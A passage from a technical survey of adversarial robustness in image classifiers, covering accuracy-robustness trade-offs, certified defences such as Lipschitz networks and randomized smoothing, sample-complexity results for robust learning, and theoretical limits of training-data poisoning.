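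From this, Zhang, Peng and Yang derived a trade-off curve for classifiers that learn from data. Let $\tau$ be the ordinary error that the designer tolerates above the minimum. The curve depends on how rough the class probabilities are and on how many inputs are nearly ambiguous. In one case they consider, the share of inputs whose class probability lies within $t$ of one half can be as large as order $\sqrt t$. The part of the attacked error that is due to the attack is then of order

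$$\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for }\tau\le\varepsilon^{3/2},\qquad \varepsilon\,\tau^{-1/3}\ \text{ for }\varepsilon^{3/2}<\tau\le\varepsilon^{3/4},\qquad \varepsilon^{3/4}\ \text{ for larger }\tau.$$

At a budget of 0.01, ignoring constants, a designer who tolerates almost no increase in ordinary error has to accept about 10 percentage points of error from the attack. Tolerating an increase of about 3 points reduces the error from the attack to about 3 points, and tolerating more brings no further gain. These figures are for the worst distribution that meets the assumptions, so the errors on a particular dataset may be much lower.

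Over a range of budgets, a learner can't achieve the best possible rates for both ordinary error and attacked error. The gap can be modest, though. In one example, the budget shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ with the number of training examples $n$, and achieving the best ordinary rate multiplies the attacked excess error by a factor of order $n^{1/24}$. For a million examples, $n^{1/24}$ is less than 2.

Simulations with 400 examples also support this. Zhang, Peng and Yang chose how much to smooth a classifier using either its ordinary error or its error under attack on held-out data. Using error under attack raised the ordinary error only modestly at large attack budgets and greatly reduced the share of inputs that an attacker could push across a boundary.

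Their trade-off theorem doesn't apply to the distributions that Morris and colleagues study, because it requires a larger share of nearly ambiguous inputs than a single well-behaved boundary produces. Whether robustness noticeably reduces accuracy therefore depends on how much of the data lies close to a boundary, as well as on the attacker's budget.

For images, there may be no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Yang and colleagues, who found that the classes in standard image benchmarks are far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and robust. The matching bounds for training images are consistent with this. If so, the accuracy networks lose when trained on attacked images may be due to the training method or a shortage of data.

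### When the budget is too large

A budget can also be large enough for the attacker to change what an image shows. A classifier that resists every change within such a budget must give the same answer for images that people would put in different classes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this by altering MNIST digits to look like other digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. People changed their answer for 37% of the images altered by a program and 88% of those altered by hand.

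The researchers then tested these images on a network certified for the same budget. The certificate guaranteed at least 87% accuracy on the test images under any permitted change. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by a person. The certificate still held, because it referred to the original image's label, and the network kept giving that label. Even networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 per pixel disagreed with people about the altered images more often than undefended networks did.

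Tramèr and colleagues also proved that the problem is hard to solve with a better distance measure. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could use it to build a perfect classifier by giving each new image the label of its nearest labeled neighbour, so finding such a measure is as hard as classification itself.

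## What guarantees can cap the damage an attacker does?

Lower bounds on the attacked error show what no classifier can do. Someone who wants to use a particular classifier needs the opposite kind of bound, a certificate that no attack within the budget can change its answer. Nobody can check infinitely many permitted changes one by one, so most certificates rely on a limit to how fast some quantity behind the answer can change. (Certificates against poisoned training data exist too, but those below concern altered inputs.)

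### Margin and rate of change

A neural network computes a score for each class and answers with the highest-scoring one. The gap between the two highest scores is the margin. Suppose that moving the input by a Euclidean distance $\delta$ never moves the list of scores by more than $L\delta$. The smallest such $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant. The gap between two scores then shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,L\delta$, which happens when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. The answer therefore stays the same for every change shorter than

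$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If $L=1$ and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.49.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with $L = 1$ had a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

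Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, 2025). Designers usually multiply the layers' constants instead, which gives a valid upper limit that is often far too high. For example, ten layers that each stretch distances by at most 2 give a limit of 1,024, even if no change to the input is doubled by all ten. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the data without stretching it. One run of such a network gives both the answer and the certificate. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

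A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer won't change within the certified radius, but not that the answer is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the attacker's budget.

The software that computes certificates can also be faulty. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than this figure allows. They also warn that a common method for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large.

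### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant and works with any classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses a version that adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the input, records the answer of a base classifier $f$, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier gives the most frequent answer. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it barely changes how often $f$ gives each answer.

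Suppose the classes are A and B, and $f$ classifies a share $p>\tfrac12$ of the noisy copies of $x$ as A. The attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to $x$, which shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. To certify this classification, we need to know how far the share classified as A can fall when $p$ is all we know about $f$.

Think of the region where $f$ answers "A" as a test between the original cloud and the shifted one. The worst region for the defender contains a share $p$ of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this region consists of the points where the likelihood ratio is on one side of a threshold. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the ratio depends only on the position along $\delta$, so the worst region is a half-space with its flat side perpendicular to $\delta$. Its edge lies a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from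 $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. The attack moves the cloud towards this edge, and the share of "A" falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half, so the vote can't change, as long as

$$\|\delta\|<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If the noise has $\sigma=0.5$ and the leading class gets 99% of the vote, the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16$. With more than two classes, the radius is $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the two leading classes.

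Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote alone can't give a larger radius, because for any longer $\delta$, some base classifier produces the same vote at $x$ and a different answer at $x+\delta$. More information can increase the radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the base classifier's Lipschitz constant to obtain a radius at least as large.

Smoothing is another margin certificate. For any base classifier, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance the input moves. In the example, it starts at 2.33 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, so the input must move at least 1.16 before $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ reaches zero, where the vote is tied.

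More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the images harder to classify. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ had a certified accuracy of 57.0% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 1. With $\sigma=1$, the figures were 32.2% and 19.3%. Sun and colleagues therefore used a second smoothed classifier to set the noise level for each image. They proved that the certificate still holds if the noise level is constant within the certified radius, which the second classifier's own certificate guarantees. The method beat an earlier adaptive one at most radii. On CIFAR-10, however, a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 did better at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, and the adaptive method did better only at larger radii such as 1.75 and 2.

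### The price of sampling

No formula gives the vote of a neural network exactly, so a program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and replaced $p$ with a lower confidence limit. Each certificate then has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider even that risk unacceptable in security-critical uses. But when all copies get the same answer, only twice as many are needed to cut the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius.

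The bigger problem is how long certification takes. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At that rate, 50,000 images take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026), which trains a separate network to predict the vote and calibrates the resulting radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the heavy sampling with a calculation on a simplified, locally linear model. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast, and up to 494 times as fast on small devices. Both methods rely on an approximation of the vote, so their certificates also depend on the quality of the approximation or its calibration.

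Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the program can conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

An attacker who stays within the radius can still do some harm by making the program abstain. The program abstains when the vote is too close, and a permitted change can bring the vote close to a tie. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear lead.

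### Small changes to every pixel

If the attacker may change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to $c$, the total change can have a Euclidean length of $c\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55c$. The radius of 1.16 therefore protects only against values of $c$ up to about 0.021. The common cap of 8/255, or 0.031, requires a radius of 1.74, and with $\sigma=0.5$ the winning class needs 99.975% of the vote to reach it.

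In general, the certified per-pixel cap is $R/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other kinds of attack, but three papers in 2020 showed that changing the noise can't improve per-pixel caps much.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assumed that every pixel gets independent noise from the same symmetric distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all pixel values. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, whose standard deviation is only $\sigma\sqrt d$, while an attacker who adds $c$ to every pixel shifts the sum by $cd$. A cap of order $\sigma/\sqrt d$ is therefore enough to change the vote. The largest cap that any such noise can certify is at most

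$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

This bound is 0.064 for $\sigma=0.5$ and votes of 99% and 1% on a CIFAR-10 image, about three times the radius that normal noise certifies. Noise spread evenly over an interval can't certify a radius above 0.0006, whatever the vote.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit that doesn't depend on the noise being independent. Blum and colleagues require the noise to protect every possible base classifier whenever the lead in the vote exceeds a given level. The total variation distance between the noise and a shifted copy of it must then stay below that level for every permitted shift, because otherwise a test that detects the shift could serve as the base classifier. The noise's variance must therefore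 grow in proportion to $d$ in at least 99% of the pixels, so in high dimensions the noise eventually obscures the image. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the Euclidean radius by $\sqrt d$ is almost the best smoothing can do. Their constants are loose, however. For a cap of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a lead of 50 percentage points, the explicit bound requires a typical standard deviation of only 0.09 per pixel, less than smoothing normally uses.

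Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) found in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that smoothing can't certify useful accuracy against perturbations larger than order $1/\sqrt d$ if the certificate uses only how often each label appears under the noise. This limit holds even when the noise varies from image to image.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids that last condition by also measuring the vote under a different noise distribution. With this extra information and some mild assumptions, it proves that the Euclidean radius can grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so the certified cap per pixel no longer has to shrink. The old conversion is still used in practice, and in October 2026 *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* credited it with state-of-the-art per-pixel certificates.

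The barrier is also less severe when extra pixels are redundant, as in the enlarged MNIST digits. A classifier can tolerate more noise by averaging each block of identical pixels, which offsets the growth of $\sqrt d$ and leaves the certified cap unchanged. Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument for high-resolution photographs. All these limits concern what can be proved from the vote about the worst possible base classifier, so a particular smoothed network may withstand much larger attacks.

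For Euclidean attacks, *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the radius that contains both a factor of $1/\sqrt d$ and the typical length of the noise vector. With normal noise of fixed $\sigma$, this length grows as $\sqrt d$, so the two factors cancel and leave a limit of about $5\sigma$ in any high dimension.

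### Exact verification and bound propagation

Exact verification translates the network and all permitted changes to the input into a system of constraints. A solver then either proves that no permitted change alters the answer or produces one that does. This problem is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 of these units.

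Bound propagation takes less computation. Layer by layer, it computes a range that contains every value each unit can take under attack. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case these ranges allow, the method certifies the answer. Otherwise it gives no result, even if no attack could change the answer.

For example, suppose the input $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, one unit computes $x+1$, another computes $x$, and the output is their difference, which is always 1. Bounding each unit separately gives ranges of 1 to 2 and 0 to 1, which allow any output from 0 to 2. If the network answers "class 1" whenever the output exceeds 0.5, its answer can never change, but this calculation fails to certify that. The bounds can get looser with each layer.

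| Method | What it proves | Cost per input | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | Whether any permitted change alters the answer | Can grow exponentially with network size | Small networks |
| Bound propagation | That no permitted change alters the answer, or nothing | Much lower than exact verification | Loose ranges in large networks |
| Lipschitz network | A safe radius | One run of the network | Needs a special design |
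| Smoothing | A safe radius for the vote, with a small chance of error | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 runs | Noise lowers accuracy |

Smoothing certifies only the vote over noisy copies of an image, so anyone who runs the base classifier once on the original image gets no guarantee. With 10,000 copies per image, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds for each certificate on a modern graphics card, which is too slow for a camera in a moving car.

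### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 test images right. A certificate covers 60 of these, and a strong attack changes the answer on 20 others. The accuracy against the worst possible attack is then at least 60%, because no attack succeeds on the certified images, and at most 70%, because 20 successful attacks are already known. The remaining 10 images are undecided. A better proof could raise the lower limit, and a better attack could reduce the upper one. Both limits must refer to the same network, budget and norm.

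The table shows recent certified accuracies against Euclidean attacks. The Lipschitz results come from Hu and colleagues, who report the best figures for this type of network. Sun and colleagues measured the smoothing results for a 2023 method that removes noise with an image generator and then classifies the cleaned image.

| Images | Method | Euclidean budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
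|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 1.0 | 73.5% | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% |

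At a budget of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the Lipschitz network, probably because smoothing can use large networks trained for other purposes. Hu and colleagues point out that most tests of smoothing cover at most 1,000 images, but the sampling error at 1,000 images is under two percentage points. A budget of 1.0 is small for a photograph. An attacker could change one color value from its minimum to its maximum, or change 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 color values by 8/255 each.

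Tests with known attacks usually follow RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench uses a standard set of four attacks and caps the change to each pixel at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 cap is 74%, according to Brau and colleagues. This is an upper limit on that network's true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower the figure.

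Certificates are far from confirming such figures. The CIFAR-10 cap corresponds to a Euclidean radius of 1.74, and the adaptive method of Sun and colleagues has a certified accuracy of only 8.8% at a radius of 1.75. They trained it for Euclidean attacks, so certificates designed for per-pixel caps may do better. On ImageNet, the cap of 4/255 corresponds to a radius of 6.1. Both Cohen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested ImageNet at noise levels up to $\sigma=1$. At that level, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 3.8, so smoothing can't certify any image against the 4/255 cap by converting it to a Euclidean radius.

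More training data improves both kinds of result, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5 percentage points to the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The network with 74% accuracy under attack was trained on 300 million artificial images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Its developers estimate that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, and that closing the remaining gap would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

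## How much does the defender lose by learning from limited or poisoned data?

The unavoidable error is the lowest error that a designer who knows how each class is distributed can reach. A designer who has only training examples will usually do worse. An attacker can add to this loss by altering the training examples, or by altering the inputs that the finished classifier receives, which makes small mistakes in learning more harmful.

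### When robust learning needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem in which ordinary learning is very easy. The two classes follow normal distributions with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$, and the designer doesn't know $\theta$. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each entry of $\theta$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 6.5. No single feature reveals much about the class, but the features together separate the classes almost perfectly.

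One labeled example is enough to reduce the error to about 1%. The designer uses the example's features as weights, reversing their signs if the example came from the class with mean $-\theta$, and classifies new inputs by the sign of the weighted sum. Each weight is mostly noise, but over 10,000 features the noise largely cancels while the signal adds up.

The noise in the weights doesn't cancel when an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.25. The attacker pushes every feature against its weight, so the damage is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and even weights that are pure noise add to this sum. Under this attack, the one-example classifier misclassifies 76% of inputs.

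Other learners do better, and Bhagoji and colleagues derived the lowest expected error for any of them. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. After $n$ examples, the best estimate $\hat\theta$ of the mean is the average example (with signs adjusted) multiplied by $n/(n+\sigma^2)$. The best classifier is the one that would be most robust if $\hat\theta$ were the true mean, so it ignores every feature whose estimated mean is within the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$. Its expected error under attack is

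$$\mathbb E\,[Q(\hat\alpha)],\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac1s\sqrt{\sum_i\max\big(|\hat\theta_i|-\varepsilon,\,0\big)^2},\qquad s^2=\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n+\sigma^2}.$$

The published proof leaves out the second term of $s^2$, which reflects the remaining uncertainty about $\theta$. The omission has little effect here because $s$ exceeds $\sigma$ by only about 1%. The table gives the lowest expected errors for the example.

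| Training examples | Without an attack | With a budget of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.004% | 6% |
| 5 | below 0.0001% | 0.7% |

Reaching 1% error under attack therefore takes about five times as many examples as reaching it without an attack. The factor grows with the dimension $d$. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow as $d^{1/4}$, so one example is still enough for ordinary learning. They proved that on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for robust learning with budgets $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, except when the budget is very small and one example is enough. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learner has an error close to 50% under attack.

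The proof of the lower bound again uses an attack that shifts the two classes towards each other. If no entry of $\hat\theta$ exceeds the budget, the attacker can shift each class by the full $\hat\theta$. Given the training data, the two shifted classes then have the same distribution, so the learner can only guess. The attacker needs to see the training data but not the classifier.

The number of extra examples needed for robust learning depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always $+1$ or $-1$, where one example is again enough for ordinary learning. Rounding each feature back to $\pm1$ undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust learning too. Linear classifiers can't round, and they still need many more examples. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the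 number of images the network needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10 the same step made no noticeable difference.

CIFAR-10 is also where a shortage of data looked most likely, because robustness learned on the training images extended poorly to new ones. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that classified nearly all the training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified 87% of the test images correctly.

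### The hardest distributions

In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (September 2026), Hanneke and Shaeiri proved a seemingly opposite result. On the hardest possible distributions, robust and ordinary learning need the same number of examples, up to a constant factor.

The theorem starts from a fixed class of rules, such as all linear classifiers. The VC dimension $v$ of the class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Suppose some rule in the class makes no errors even under attack. Then

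$$n=O\!\left(\frac{v+\ln(1/\delta)}{e}\right)$$

examples are enough to learn a classifier with an attacked error of at most $e$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If even the best rule makes errors, $e^2$ replaces $e$, and the guarantee is an attacked error at most $e$ above that rule's. The attacker's permitted changes can be anything at all, as long as the learner knows them. Ordinary learning on the hardest distributions needs just as many examples, up to the constant. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, had published the same result in August for the case with a perfect rule. Earlier upper bounds could grow exponentially with $v$.

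This is consistent with the Gaussian result because the two theorems make different comparisons. Linear classifiers with 10,000 features have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so ordinary learning to 1% error can take on the order of a million examples on the hardest distributions. In the Gaussian problem, ordinary learning takes one example and robust learning takes five, both far below that worst case. An attacker can therefore multiply the number of examples needed for an easy problem several times without increasing the number needed for the hardest problems. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn had already noted in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) that a general method solves the hard case of Schmidt and colleagues with a number of examples proportional to $d$.

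Adversarial training amounts to choosing, from a class of rules, the one that the attacker can defeat on the fewest training examples. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed that this can fail however much data there is, even for some classes with $v=1$. In the new proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri instead apply robust training to many random subsets of the data, where each subset includes each example with probability one half, and combine the resulting rules by a vote.

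We can see why voting works by leaving out one example at a time and testing the vote of the rules trained without it. Suppose the attacker can alter the inputs of $q$ of the $n$ examples so that the vote is wrong on each when it is left out. For each of these examples, at least half the rules trained without it are wrong on its altered input, while every rule trained with it is right. A rule that is wrong on $r$ of the altered inputs must therefore come from a subset that lacks those $r$ examples, and only a fraction $2^{-r}$ of all subsets lack them.

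Hanneke and Shaeiri show that at least one subset in 16 gives a rule that is wrong on at least $q/5$ of the altered inputs. However, a class with VC dimension $v$ can produce at most $(2.72\,q/v)^v$ different patterns of errors on $q\ge v$ inputs. Each pattern with $q/5$ or more errors comes from at most a share $2^{-q/5}$ of the subsets, so

$$\frac1{16}\le\left(\frac{2.72\,q}{v}\right)^{v}2^{-q/5}.$$

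This is impossible when $q$ exceeds $60v$. The expected attacked error after training on $n-1$ examples is therefore at most $60v/n$. The constant 60 makes this bound too loose for practical use. With 10,000 features, the bound guarantees an expected attacked error of at most 1% only after 60 million examples.

In the worst case, robust learning does take more computation than ordinary learning. Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner that relies on robust training has to run it at least $2^{v+1}-1$ times, or its attacked error can exceed 20% even with unlimited data. Ordinary learning needs only three runs of ordinary training. For linear classifiers, a number of robust training runs proportional to $v$ is enough.

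### When the boundary can have any shape

A fixed class of rules is itself a strong assumption. Zhang, Peng and Yang assume only that the probability of class 1 varies smoothly from input to input. Let $s$ be the degree of smoothness, and suppose the share of inputs whose class probability lies within $t$ of one half is at most of order $t^a$. For $as<1$, the best possible learner's error under attack exceeds the lowest error without an attack by an amount of order

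$$n^{-s(1+a)/(2s+d)}+\varepsilon^{s(1+a)/(s+1)}.$$

The first term is the loss from learning from only $n$ examples, and is the same as without an attacker. The second term is the loss from the attack, and it remains even if the designer knows the distribution exactly. In the earlier case with $s=1$, $a=1/2$ and a budget of 0.01, the second term is about 0.03. With one feature, the first term falls to that level after about 1,000 examples, and more data then helps little. With ten features this takes about $10^{12}$ examples, so at any realistic sample size the defender loses far more from a shortage of data than from the attack.

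When the class probability is smoother in some features than in others, the amount the defender loses by learning from data depends on an average of the features' smoothness, but the amount it loses to the attack depends only on the roughest feature. Zhang, Peng and Yang also built a classifier that achieves these rates, except in some borderline cases, without knowing the smoothness in advance.

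### Enough data but too much computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn distinguished the amount of data a learner needs from the computing time it needs. Suppose the designer has a list of $N$ candidate classifiers, one of which is robust. The probability that a clearly worse candidate looks good on $n$ random examples shrinks exponentially in $n$, so a number of examples proportional to $\ln N$ is enough to eliminate all the bad candidates. A list of $2^d$ candidates therefore needs on the order of $d$ examples, but checking the candidates one by one takes time exponential in $d$.

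For some problems, learning a robust classifier may require an impractical amount of computation. The same paper constructs a problem in which two classes are well separated along a few hidden directions of a high-dimensional space, but the data looks normally distributed by most statistical measures. An extra feature reveals the label, so ordinary learning is easy, but the attacker can overwrite that feature. The paper proves that any algorithm that uses only averages over the data, including training by gradient descent, needs exponentially many averages to learn a robust classifier, even though one exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it.

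A second construction applies to every fast algorithm but relies on cryptography. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) defines a task in which class 0 consists of random bit strings and class 1 of strings that a generator computes from a much shorter random seed. The generator can produce so few strings that a random one almost certainly differs from all of them in many places. A classifier can therefore tolerate changes comparable in size to the inputs. Anyone who knows the generator's secret key, the two prime factors of a large number, can classify quickly. Without the key, no fast algorithm does much better than guessing, provided a standard problem in number theory is hard.

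These tasks prove that hardness can cause vulnerability, but they are artificial, and nothing suggests that photographs contain a hidden key. Hardness might also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) examines whether a classifier could be secure because changes that would fool it exist but take too long to find, much as encryption is secure only against attackers with limited computing power.

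For normally distributed inputs, making a classifier robust adds little computing time. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) considers classifiers for which the share of inputs within any distance $r$ of the boundary is at most $Kr$. For a single flat boundary, $K$ is at most about 0.8. The paper's algorithm learns a classifier whose ordinary error is at most $e$ above that of the best such classifier. If the attacker can move each input by up to $r$, the share of inputs within reach of the learned classifier's boundary is at most a constant times $Kr$. These guarantees hold even if the labels are noisy or follow no rule in the class.

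When $Kr$ is at most of order $e$, the running time is $d^{K^2/e^2}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches a lower bound for learning the same class without robustness, again for algorithms that use only averages. Earlier algorithms of similar speed fitted a polynomial to the labels and classified by its sign. The resulting classifiers were accurate, but their boundaries could pass close to a large share of the inputs. Lange and colleagues add a variable for the distance the attacker can move an input and constrain the polynomial's slope, which limits how much its value can change within that distance.

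The algorithm is efficient only in that its running time is polynomial in $d$ for fixed $K$ and $e$. With $K=0.8$ and $e=0.1$, the exponent is 64, ignoring constants. The hard task of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn is not a counterexample, because the gap between its classes means its inputs aren't exactly normal.

### Corrupted training examples

All these learners assume that their training data is correct. In 1993, Michael Kearns and Ming Li found how much error is unavoidable when an attacker can corrupt that data. In their model, called malicious noise, the attacker gets to replace each training example with probability $\beta$, choosing both the new input and its label.

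Suppose two rules are possible and they disagree only on one input $u$, which makes up a share $e$ of the data. The attacker uses every replacement to submit $u$ with the wrong label. The training data then contain $u$ with the right label at a rate of $(1-\beta)e$ and with the wrong label at a rate of $\beta$. The two rates are equal when

$$(1-\beta)\,e=\beta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta=\frac{e}{1+e}.$$

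At this point, the training data look the same whichever rule is true. Any answer the learner gives on $u$ is wrong under one of the rules, and the learner's error is then $e$. More data doesn't help, and an attacker who controls a larger share of the examples can get the same result by leaving some of them unchanged. So for a learner to guarantee an error below 1%, the corrupted share must be below 0.99%. If 10% of the examples are corrupt, no learner can guarantee an error below 11.1%.

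The limit is exact if the learner has unlimited computing time. The true rule disagrees only with corrupted examples, so the rule with the fewest disagreements disagrees with at most a share $\beta$ of all examples. Even if all its disagreements are with clean examples, it misclassifies at most a share $\beta/(1-\beta)$ of the clean examples, which equals the $e$ in the lower bound. With enough examples relative to the VC dimension, approximately the same bound holds for new data. An attacker who can also choose which examples to replace is stronger, but the same counting argument limits the error to $2\beta$.

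Even a low limit on a detector's overall error can be useless, because the detector can stay within it and still miss every attack. Suppose attacks make up 1% of a plant's readings and all look alike. An attacker who forges about 1% of the training records can make these readings appear equally often with the labels "attack" and "normal", so the detector can't learn whether to raise an alarm. It can then miss every attack with an overall error of only 1%.

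### Replacing examples without false labels

False labels are something a careful designer can check for. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker can succeed without them. Fix one input that the attacker wants the classifier to get wrong. Suppose that with $m$ clean training examples, the learner produces a classifier that fails on this input with probability $p$. Then an attacker who replaces at most

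$$\sqrt{m\,\ln\frac{1}{p\,\gamma}}$$

examples with other correctly labeled ones can raise that probability to at least $1-\gamma$. With a million examples, about 3,035 replacements, or 0.3% of the training set, raise a 1% chance of failure to 99%.

The theorem follows from concentration of measure, applied to training sets instead of inputs. The training sets that lead to a failure on the chosen input have probability $p$, and almost every other training set can be turned into one of them with the stated number of replacements.

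The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the input in advance and sees the entire training set before changing anything. The learner must be deterministic, so that the training set determines the classifier. The examples must be independent, and the failure must already be possible with some clean training set. The proof doesn't provide a fast way to find the right replacements.

The defender gets little protection from a failure being rare. If the failure has a probability of one in a million instead of 1%, the attacker must replace about 4,290 training examples instead of 3,035. The share the attacker must replace shrinks as the training set grows, from 3% of 10,000 examples to 0.03% of 100 million.

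This is consistent with the $2\beta$ limit, by which replacing 0.3% of the examples can't push the overall error much above 0.6% for the rule with the fewest disagreements. One chosen input hardly affects the overall error, and attacking another input may require different replacements. Mahloujifar and colleagues also have a version for overall error, in which $p$ is the probability that the error exceeds a given level on clean data. With a million examples, $p$ can be tiny. If $p$ is $e^{-10{,}000}$, the formula allows the attacker 100,000 replacements, a tenth of the training set.

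### A certificate against poisoning

Voting can also limit what a poisoner achieves. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a certificate called deep partition aggregation. The designer assigns each training example to one of several parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that example, then trains one classifier on each part and has the classifiers vote. Each example the attacker adds or removes affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

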